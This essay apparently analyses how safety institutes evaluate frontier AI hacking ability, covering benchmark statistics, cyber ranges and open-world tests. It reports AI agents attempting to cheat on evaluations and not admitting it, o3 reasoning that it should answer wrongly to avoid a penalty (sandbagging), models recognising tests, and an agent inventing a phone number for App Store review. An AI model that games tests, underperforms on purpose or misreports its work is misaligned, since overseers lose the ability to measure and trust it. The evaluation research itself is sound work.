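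Most attempts to cheat fail, so they don't raise the score. CAISI found that every model it examined on Cybench had tried to guess a flag at least once, but none had guessed correctly. In July 2026, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

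Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit it. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people review the records behind all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. It warns that its checks may become less effective as models improve.

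Cheating has made one important result almost unusable. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. R&D World reported that discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three figures robust. The 11-hour figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The 270-hour figure is probably too high, because it counts work the model didn't do.

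A real attacker doesn't have to follow the test's rules, so a shortcut that breaks them can still be relevant to real-world risk if it would also exist outside the test. Overloading a server can take a real one offline, even though it doesn't show whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. Finding the flag in a published walkthrough is less relevant, because an attacker wouldn't have a walkthrough for a company's network.

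Rules against cheating can also make a test harder than the real task. CAISI now tells agents on CVE-Bench not to look up exploit code for the flaw, although an attacker could. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise on internet access, in which software tests run fully offline while agents in hacking tests can install packages and visit approved sites. Agents had legitimate uses for the internet, such as reading documentation, so cutting it off altogether could lower their scores even when they weren't cheating. AISI has also tightened internet access since its own agents acted against real people.

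### What agents' records reveal

A pass or fail does not show whether the agent cheated, lacked a tool or faced an impossible task. Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue that testers need to read the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. They demonstrated this on the airline section of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests while following company policy.

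The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used two language models to assess whether each result should have counted as correct, then checked the tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed: nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors.

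Across 13 agents, the average score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. That implies an average of only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so the flaws had made half the test nearly impossible to pass. The score measured the chance that an agent succeeds five times in a row. This strict standard suits an airline that needs a dependable assistant, but it would understate the danger from an attacker who needs only one success.

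The result shows how much a faulty test can hide, but it comes from a customer-service test and doesn't show how many of AISI's or CAISI's tasks have similar faults. Reading logs is also expensive when a record contains millions of tokens, and the language models that do much of the reading make mistakes. CAISI found that its automated reviewers were more reliable when it gave them the intended solution, and it had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported.

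### Models that recognize a test

AI agents can sometimes work out that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent running in a sandbox on its platform had identified the institute by name. This doesn't in itself make a capability score wrong, because a model can't recover a hidden flag just by knowing that the exercise is artificial, unless that helps it find a shortcut. A success is still evidence of skill if a review of the log supports it.

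A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Trends Report found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but as of December 2025 AISI had no evidence that they tried it spontaneously. However, Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. Recognizing a test is a more serious problem when the test measures what a model tends to do, since the model can behave well during the test and differently elsewhere.

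## When a score predicts performance on tasks that were not tested

Even when testers allow a large token budget, use a good scaffold and check carefully for cheating, a score measures performance only on the tasks in the suite. To predict performance on other tasks, such as breaking into a particular company, readers need either evidence that those tasks are hard for the same reasons as the tested ones, or a theory of which abilities both require.

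A score on one task may not predict performance on another task in the same subject if the two are hard for different reasons. Two tasks may both involve breaking into a web server, but one is hard because the software is unfamiliar, and the other because it takes 200 steps without a serious mistake. A model that copes well with unfamiliar software may still fail the longer task. Its record on long software repairs might predict that failure better than its record on web server tasks.

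### Theories of what a score measures

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators always rely on a theory of capability, usually without stating it. AISI averages success rates over a suite of tasks, which amounts to using classical test theory. This theory treats a score as true ability plus random error and counts every task as equally informative. CAISI's trend charts rely on item response theory instead.

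Cognitive diagnostic models, which also come from educational testing, describe a test-taker by a list of separate skills and each task by the skills it needs:

P(success) = 1 − *s* if the test-taker has the skills the task needs, and *g* otherwise

Here *s* is the chance of a slip and *g* is the chance of a lucky guess. The evaluator also has to decide whether a task needs all of its listed skills or any one of them, and that decision can matter more than the scores. For example, a model with an independent 80% chance of managing each of three steps will succeed 51% of the time (0.8³) if a new task needs all three, and 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³) if any one is enough. An attacker who must find a flaw, exploit it and then move through the network needs all three, while one who can get in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a phishing email needs only one.

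To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same results, from seven small open models on eight language tasks. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. One of the two skill-based theories explained poor results on recommending films as weak social reasoning. The other explained much of the failure as a lack of world knowledge, which it included as a separate skill, and so produced markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

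Jo and Wilson also object to these theories' shared assumption that errors are random. People's slips are roughly random, but a language model's errors shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text, so repeating a question in the same words doesn't average them out.

The experiment gives evaluators a good reason to state their theory, but it isn't evidence that doing so improves predictions, because Jo and Wilson didn't use any of the four theories to predict results on new tasks. They consider the objection that predicting real outcomes matters more than having an interpretable score, and reply that the two are complementary and that an explicit theory clarifies what a test is predicting. But a government could use a formula with no theory of skills if the formula predicted well enough.

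### Predicting one benchmark from others

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built such a formula. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. Their method converts percentages to log-odds, standardizes each benchmark and then predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as:

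*x* = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The *u* values belong to the model and the *v* values to the benchmark. The method estimates all of them from the scores, without information about what the benchmarks test. The median prediction error was 4.6 percentage points. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

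This supports the idea that benchmark scores share a lot of information. The researchers also tested the harder case of predicting a new model's scores from only older models' scores and a few of its own. Across 27 models, the median error was 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. But these figures understate the prediction error, because the researchers counted each known score as an error of zero. Some of the models may have had as few as 21 scores. With ten of those known, the median error is the smallest of the eleven actual prediction errors.

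A median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a similar exercise with 54 benchmark measures for AI agents. The typical error was 22 points on ResearchCodeBench, 20 on FinanceAgent and 17 on LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research. Governments most need to predict results on specialized tests like these, because specialized skills raise more concern than school mathematics.

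Hacking may also be harder to predict from general ability than most subjects. Zeng and Papailiopoulos separated their scores into two underlying factors. The main one was general capability, and the second distinguished between kinds of task. CyberGym, the large set of real software vulnerabilities, was among the five benchmarks at one extreme of the second factor, along with benchmarks of competition mathematics and web research.

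Even a single benchmark can combine very different results. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that scored 43.1% overall, but 61.3% on social forum tasks and 14.6% on content management. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at others that seem simpler, such as counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. So a model's success on a hard task doesn't guarantee that it can do an easier one.

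The formula has a more basic limit for judging risk, because it can predict a model's score on a benchmark only from other models' scores on that benchmark. There are no such scores for attacks on hospitals, so it can't predict how well a model would carry one out.

A theory of abilities could help predict performance on untested tasks, because people can judge what a task demands before any model has tried it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tested this with 15 language models and 63 tasks. The researchers rated how much each task demanded of various abilities, built a profile of each model's abilities, and predicted whether the model would succeed on a given item. These predictions were better than those of methods that learned from the task text without such ratings, and the advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks. This supports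 Jo and Wilson's position better than their own experiment does, although the models date from early 2025 at the latest.

### Runs, tasks and environments

A tester without such a theory can still sample more widely. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes generalizability theory, a branch of the theory of testing, as the study of how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. In a hacking test, the score could have differed with other runs of the same task, other tasks in the same environment (such as one company's network or one piece of software), or other environments.

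If testers draw at random at each level, the standard error (SE) of the average score is given by:

SE² = σ_E²/*n*_E + σ_T²/(*n*_E *n*_T) + σ_R²/(*n*_E *n*_T *n*_R)

There are *n*_E environments, *n*_T tasks in each, and *n*_R runs of each task. The three σ values are the standard deviations between environments, between tasks within an environment, and between runs of a task. The number of runs appears only in the last term, so adding runs can't reduce the other two terms.

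Suppose a model succeeds half the time on average, and the standard deviations are 20 points between environments, 30 between tasks and 35 between runs.

| Environments | Tasks in each | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 22.4 points |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 22.1 points |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 20.3 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 7.8 points |

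With a single environment, doing a hundred times as many runs barely changes the error. Even infinitely many tasks would leave an error of 20 points, which is all of the variation between environments. Spreading the original 100 runs over ten environments cuts the error by almost two-thirds, but building the nine extra environments takes far more work than doing more runs in the first.

A tester who uses only one environment can't estimate how much scores vary between environments, so the published error bar can't include that variation. The same is true of any other condition that stays fixed throughout a test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying such conditions or reporting separately how sensitive the result is to them.

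Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this effect with the choice of scaffold. They analyzed nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks and calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited tasks, the reliability would be:

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/*n*_A)

The numerator is the variance between models. σ_MA² is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and *n*_A is the number of scaffolds. The formula does not include the number of tasks, so it gives the highest reliability that adding tasks can achieve. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, adding tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to only 0.153 at most. The largest possible gain on any of the nine benchmarks was about 0.1.

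The same benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, at 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore be much more reliable for comparing these combinations than for comparing the models in them. The estimates for models are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. This supports CAISI's practice of combining many tests when the question is which model is more capable in general. To support a claim about hacking, the added tests would have to be hacking tests in different kinds of environment. ExploitBench covers 41 software flaws, but they are all in V8. Hardy and colleagues also point out that a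 score can predict performance on new tasks similar to a benchmark's without the benchmark representing real-world use.

### What successes and failures show

All this concerns averages, but a government may only want to know whether a model can do a task at all. If the log shows that the model completed the task once without cheating, then it can do that task under those conditions, no matter how many other attempts failed.

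Failures are harder to interpret, because a failure shows that a model can't do a real task only if the testers drew out the model's best performance and the test was no harder than the task. The first condition matters because the choice of tool can change the result. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 completed its one full exploit only in OpenAI's own tool.

The difficulty of the test affects successes too:

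| | Model succeeds | Model fails despite good elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Test easier than the real task | Weak evidence that it can do the real task | Strong evidence that it can't |
| Test harder than the real task | Strong evidence that it can do the real task | Weak evidence that it can't |

Developers who argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous need to show that it fails a test that is easier than the real-world task. It is often unclear whether a test is easier overall, because it can be easier in one way and harder in another. ExploitBench, for example, tells the model where the flaw is but uses unusually well-defended software. Failing an apparently easier task is also less conclusive for an AI model than for a person, because AI capabilities are more uneven.

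Failures are also weak evidence when there are few attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all ten attempts in a test about 90% of the time. An attacker who used it against 300 similar targets would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also say that models have become harder to test reliably before release, because they more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

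### Kimi K3 on two hacking tests

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Their assessment covers ExploitBench and The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench percentages in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

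| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flags captured | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

A model earns five of ExploitBench's 16 flags by reaching the faulty code and showing that the flaw has an effect, such as a crash. A model that captured only those five for every flaw would score 31%, close to Kimi K3's result. Kimi K3's flags may have been spread differently, but it never reached the highest level.

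Kimi K3 finished no exploits in 41 tries on ExploitBench, but it once completed the 32-step network attack, which takes an expert 20 hours. Someone who saw only the ExploitBench result would probably have predicted that the model couldn't complete the attack, while someone who saw only the completed attack might have expected at least a few full exploits.

Both tests ranked the models in the same order, with the leading American models well ahead of Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence that one test predicts the other, since two unrelated tests would put three competitors in the same order one time in six. The size of the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models was less consistent. Kimi K3 captured 42% as many flags as they did but got 60% as far through the network.

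A likely reason for the mismatch is that the tests reward different abilities. ExploitBench requires a model to overcome a series of very hard technical obstacles in one program. The Last Ones requires it to keep track of where it is through many steps, in a network deliberately built with a way through. This explanation is easy to give after seeing the results, but a theory useful for prediction would have let AISI estimate beforehand roughly how far a model with Kimi K3's ExploitBench score should get in The Last Ones.

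American models have shown a similar mismatch. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same on AISI's expert-level exercises, averaging 71.4% and 68.6%, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But in Lee and Brumley's main test, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 none.

The Decoder suggests a reason Kimi K3 did better on general benchmarks than on hacking. A US official has accused Moonshot AI of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, which would contain little about hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If the accusation is true, general scores would be a poor guide to the hacking ability of any model trained this way. Such training wouldn't explain why Kimi K3's two hacking results conflict.

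The two results are also weak evidence about real attacks, because the target Kimi K3 failed on is harder than most real ones and the network it succeeded in is easier than a well-defended one. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They limit the claim to weak targets, but still extend a success in one simulated network to a whole class of real ones.

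The success rate is uncertain even for that one network. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the true rate. If the true rate is 10%, there was a 35% chance that all ten attempts would fail. AISI and CAISI would then have reported that the model got about halfway through the network and never finished, and readers might have concluded that it couldn't finish.

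### Open-world evaluations

Giving a model a real task is one way to narrow the gap between test and reality. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose doing this regularly to complement benchmarks. Three of its authors work at AISI. In a typical open-world evaluation, an agent works in a real setting on one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study the logs in detail instead of relying on a single score.

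Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI models can do. Developers can train models on any task that is specified precisely enough to grade automatically, so scores can rise without the same improvement in real work. An agent that could do a job may also fail the test because a website asks it to prove that it's human.

For their first trial, they had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This involved writing the code, signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded but needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. They also found in the logs that it had invented a phone number for the review, which a pass-or-fail grade would not have shown.

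The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. In a larger experiment, Anthropic spent about $20,000 having its agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Repeating that 100 times to get a success rate would cost $2 million, a fifth of CAISI's annual budget.

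Each evaluation is usually a single run of a single task. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one run can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. A success shows that a task is feasible, but not how often an agent would complete it. Human help can make it unclear how much the agent did by itself. The internet also changes, so results from the same evaluation a year later may not be comparable. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention, publishing the logs and, where possible, reporting the success rate for a given budget.

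Despite these limits, an open-world success shows that an ability works with real systems and institutions, which benchmark runs cannot show, however many there are. It can also give early warning. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, so that the company could prepare for agents submitting apps in bulk. A comparable test of hacking would be harder to arrange, because breaking into a real network is a crime without the owner's consent, and an owner who has consented may watch more closely than most victims would.

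## Simulated company networks as a closer test of hacking ability

Testers who can't attack a real company can use a cyber range, which imitates a company's computers, accounts and services. CAISI describes the usual design as a chain of weaknesses, arranged by experts, that starts when the attacker already has access to the network. AISI has reported results from five ranges, and models have now completed attacks on all of them, including one that AISI expected to stay unsolved for much longer.

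### From single exercises to whole attacks

AISI built ranges because even its expert-level exercises test one skill at a time. A real attack may link dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours to weeks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Ghanem described this change of approach in February 2025, when AISI wanted its ranges to have a mix of operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive tools, the last of these to be added.

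In an exercise, the model is given the program to attack, but in a network it has to decide which machine to try, and many leads go nowhere. It also has to keep track of what it has found. A password from one machine may be useless until the model reaches another machine hours later, by which time its scaffold may have replaced the early record with a summary. The model also has to notice and correct its mistakes, because one unnoticed error can waste the rest of the attempt.

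Arithmetic shows why long attacks are much harder than short ones. Suppose an attack has 32 consecutive steps, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Recovery from errors changes these numbers greatly. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of steps on the first try. If it notices each failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, it fails at only 1% of steps and completes the attack 72% of the time instead of 3%. Short exercises are a poor way to distinguish a model that recovers from one that doesn't.

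### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 completed once, targets a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. It runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, along a route that AISI deliberately left open.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in three of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving with more tokens at that limit. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

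The attempts were more uneven than the averages suggest. Three complete attacks account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. If every step were equally likely to stop the model, one that finishes 30% of the time would get through about 12 steps in a typical failed attempt. Mythos Preview usually got further than that before failing, which suggests a few steps well into the attack are much harder than the rest. The rise in the average from 16 steps to 22 may therefore mean that the model sometimes got past one or two hard steps, rather than that it was about a third better at everything.

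The AI Security Institute reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. These counts are too small to rank the models with confidence. If two equally good models finished nine of 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen about 37% of the time. The same calculation applies when comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview.

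Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. Tests built as a chain of steps generally have this weakness, because a model that fails early never attempts the later steps and the result doesn't show whether it could do them.

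The later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so this seven-step attack was, if anything, harder for the model than the 32-step one. The number of steps depends on how the designers divide up the work and is a poor way to compare difficulty between ranges.

Both ranges were easier than most real networks in that they had no defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to weak targets, as it later did for Kimi K3. It also predicted that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it planned new ones with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

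### Zero Energy

AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way through a company network whose designers planned against likely threats, had experts review the design, and did not deliberately leave a way through.

The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security, as Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The corporate, management and research departments have separate account systems. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and each machine has protective software. AISI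 told the models to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers and gave them no further guidance.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Attacks completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

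GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth attempt, but an unrelated technical fault cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That time made the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), but the model's median attempt took almost three times as long. Some reports also compare the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. AISI's published summaries give no human time for Zero Energy, so they don't show how much faster the model was than an expert.

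GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones, so a bigger budget doesn't explain why it could solve a harder range. Its 12 successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence about this one network, though a model that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

AISI was most struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defended systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. The earlier ranges may partly explain why this was new, since a model that can find a planted weakness has little need to do research. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, so the change can't all be due to the range. AISI noted that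 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Removing the planted route matters because planted weaknesses can make models look much more capable than they are. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm. Every model scored close to the maximum against a flaw the testers had planted, but all nine frontier models scored zero against a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. One flaw is a small sample, and the task was stricter than Zero Energy, because Booz Allen's models had to deal with one particular flaw, while an intruder can use any route that works. Still, the contrast shows why success on The Last Ones was weak evidence about networks without a planted route, and why Zero Energy is a better test.

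### Kimi K3.1 Pro on the newer ranges

A week later, AISI published a comparison of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The two models did about equally well on three new ranges, which Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* names as Doing Life, Doing Life Advanced and Zero Energy.

Doing Life imitates a small corporate network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, the network accepts only stronger login methods, and machines sign their traffic so that others can't forge it, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) also lists patched machines among the ranges' defenses. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 worked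 in the same scaffold without internet access. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot had released it.

Kimi completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 completed it in two of ten. Kimi also completed Doing Life Advanced once. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

These results only weakly support the claim that the two models are comparable. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. Their shared failure on Zero Energy is little evidence that they are equally good, because two models of very different ability can both score zero on a range that is too hard. The results are better evidence that a model anyone can download can sometimes take over a small network with standard protections.

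*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker would also pay for failed attempts. If the $42 covers only the successful attempts on Doing Life, and failed ones cost about the same, then at one success in every 3.3 attempts, each success would cost about $140 in total. That is still cheap, so price would do little to protect such a network. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

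### What Zero Energy leaves out

Even Zero Energy differs from the networks of most companies. Some of the differences helped the models and others made their work harder.

| Difference from a real company network | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| No security team watches or responds | Easier |
| Some Windows protections are off | Easier |
| Security updates date from before September 2026 | Easier than an up-to-date network |
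| The goal is narrow | Easier |
| A mistake gave access to internal systems | Easier than attacking from outside |
| No old, forgotten systems | Harder |
| No internet access for the model | Harder |
| No real users | Mostly harder |
| Small size | Could go either way |
| No cloud systems | Could go either way |

AISI turned off the Windows protections that help keep login secrets from an intruder, because they didn't work well on the range's simulated computers. These protections would block some methods of attack in a company that uses them. The missing security updates probably matter less, since many organizations are also a few months behind. The narrow goal matters more for judging harm than for judging skill, because a criminal who has gained control of a network still has to steal the data or disrupt the business, often while keeping access for days or weeks.

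Real companies also have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacks, such as old servers that nobody maintains and employees who reuse passwords and open attachments. An attacker could use either, although employees sometimes notice that something is wrong and report it. An attacker could also look up technical documents and download tools, which the models couldn't do without the internet.

A small network offers fewer ways in but is simpler to explore. Leaving out cloud systems has similarly mixed effects. According to Thesis9, they would add ways in but also give an attacker more to navigate. Cloud systems also require some different skills. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that a network entirely on a company's own premises is "unusual today," so Zero Energy does not show how well the models would do in the kind of network most companies now have.

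#### The accidental head start

AISI meant the models to start outside the company's internal network, but a mistake in its network setup let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into outward-facing machines. The models still had no login credentials. AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who has already gained a foothold.

This makes the range easier than AISI intended. It also weakens the claim that nobody had given the models a way in, because part of the route was open, though by accident. Nobody can tell from these runs how often the models would have succeeded from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

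The mistake matters less for the comparison with the earlier ranges, because AISI deliberately gave models initial access in those. It is also little reassurance to a company whose staff might let an intruder in by falling for a phishing email, because the result still covers everything after the intruder gets in.

#### The absence of defenders

The lack of a security team is probably the most important difference. Protective software blocks or reports what it recognizes, but a person can investigate a strange pattern, cut a machine off from the network and change stolen passwords. Nobody did any of this on Zero Energy, where attacks typically lasted 15 hours or more.

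The Astra models' way of working could get them caught by a team like that, because experiments on unfamiliar systems often fail and each failure can leave a trace. If, for illustration, each experiment had an independent 1% chance of leading someone to stop the attack, a model that ran 100 would have a 37% chance of going unstopped, and one that ran 300 would have a 5% chance. But a model told to stay hidden might take fewer risks, and many companies have nobody watching at night, or at all.

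Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 52% for the model on short evasion exercises, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting through defenses, but not at avoiding notice. If that is right, a range with an alert security team might show a much smaller gap between the two models than Zero Energy did. However, short exercises are an imperfect guide to behavior over 40 hours, and AISI has published no results from a range with responding defenders that could test this.

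### Whether the result is a floor

AISI says readers should treat the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling." Its reasons are good when applied to the models' skill. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The two Astra models have also saturated the range. AISI also says the results support OpenAI's decision to put both models in the top category of its own cyber risk scale.

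But the minimum a model can do in Zero Energy is not necessarily the minimum it can do in a real company. If defenders would have stopped most of the attacks, the model's success rate against a well-guarded company could be far below 100%, even if it is more capable than the test showed. AISI acknowledges in its list of caveats that the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage.

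Sceptics have more reason to doubt that the model could beat strong defenses than to doubt its skill. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in various targets, which could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets." This appears to conflict with AISI's result, because in every completed attempt the same model solved Zero Energy, a range that AISI describes as hardened. The most likely explanation is that the two testers set different standards. Zero Energy follows many good practices but has some protections turned off and nobody defending it, and Irregular may have reserved "fully hardened" for better-protected targets. Until the testers describe their targets in comparable terms, companies can learn little from the word "hardened" about whether their own networks would withstand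 an attack.

Epoch AI relays the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various hacking benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a high score as a forecast of immediate disaster. It is a weaker objection to the Zero Energy result, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards and the model's best recorded performance was on an undefended range with a planted route.

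On this evidence, the Astra models without safeguards can probably take control of a modest, unwatched network with good basic security if they have a foothold and enough time. Many organizations have networks like this. Companies with an active security team have reason to test their defenses against such models, but the result doesn't show how those defenses would perform.

### How long a range stays hard

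The ranges have been better at recording progress than at predicting it. SpecterOps, which helped AISI design and build its first ranges, described its environments in an April brochure as demanding enough to make AI's limitations measurable (SpecterOps, 2026). That month AISI reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones, and by May a model had finished Cooling Tower too. AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer." AISI has revised its forecasts upward several times this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

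These forecasters have privileged access to the models and long experience of testing them, and their errors have gone in the same direction. That is a reason to distrust the next claim that a range will last, although a few misjudgments in one unusually fast year don't show that forecasters will always underestimate the models.

Results on short exercises didn't give much warning either. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on network attack exercises and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, yet Sol failed Zero Energy every time and Astra solved it every time. Such a jump is less surprising given that a modest improvement on each task can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If an attack needs ten tasks in a row, a model with an 85% chance at each will finish only about 20% of the time, compared with 100% for a model that never fails a task.

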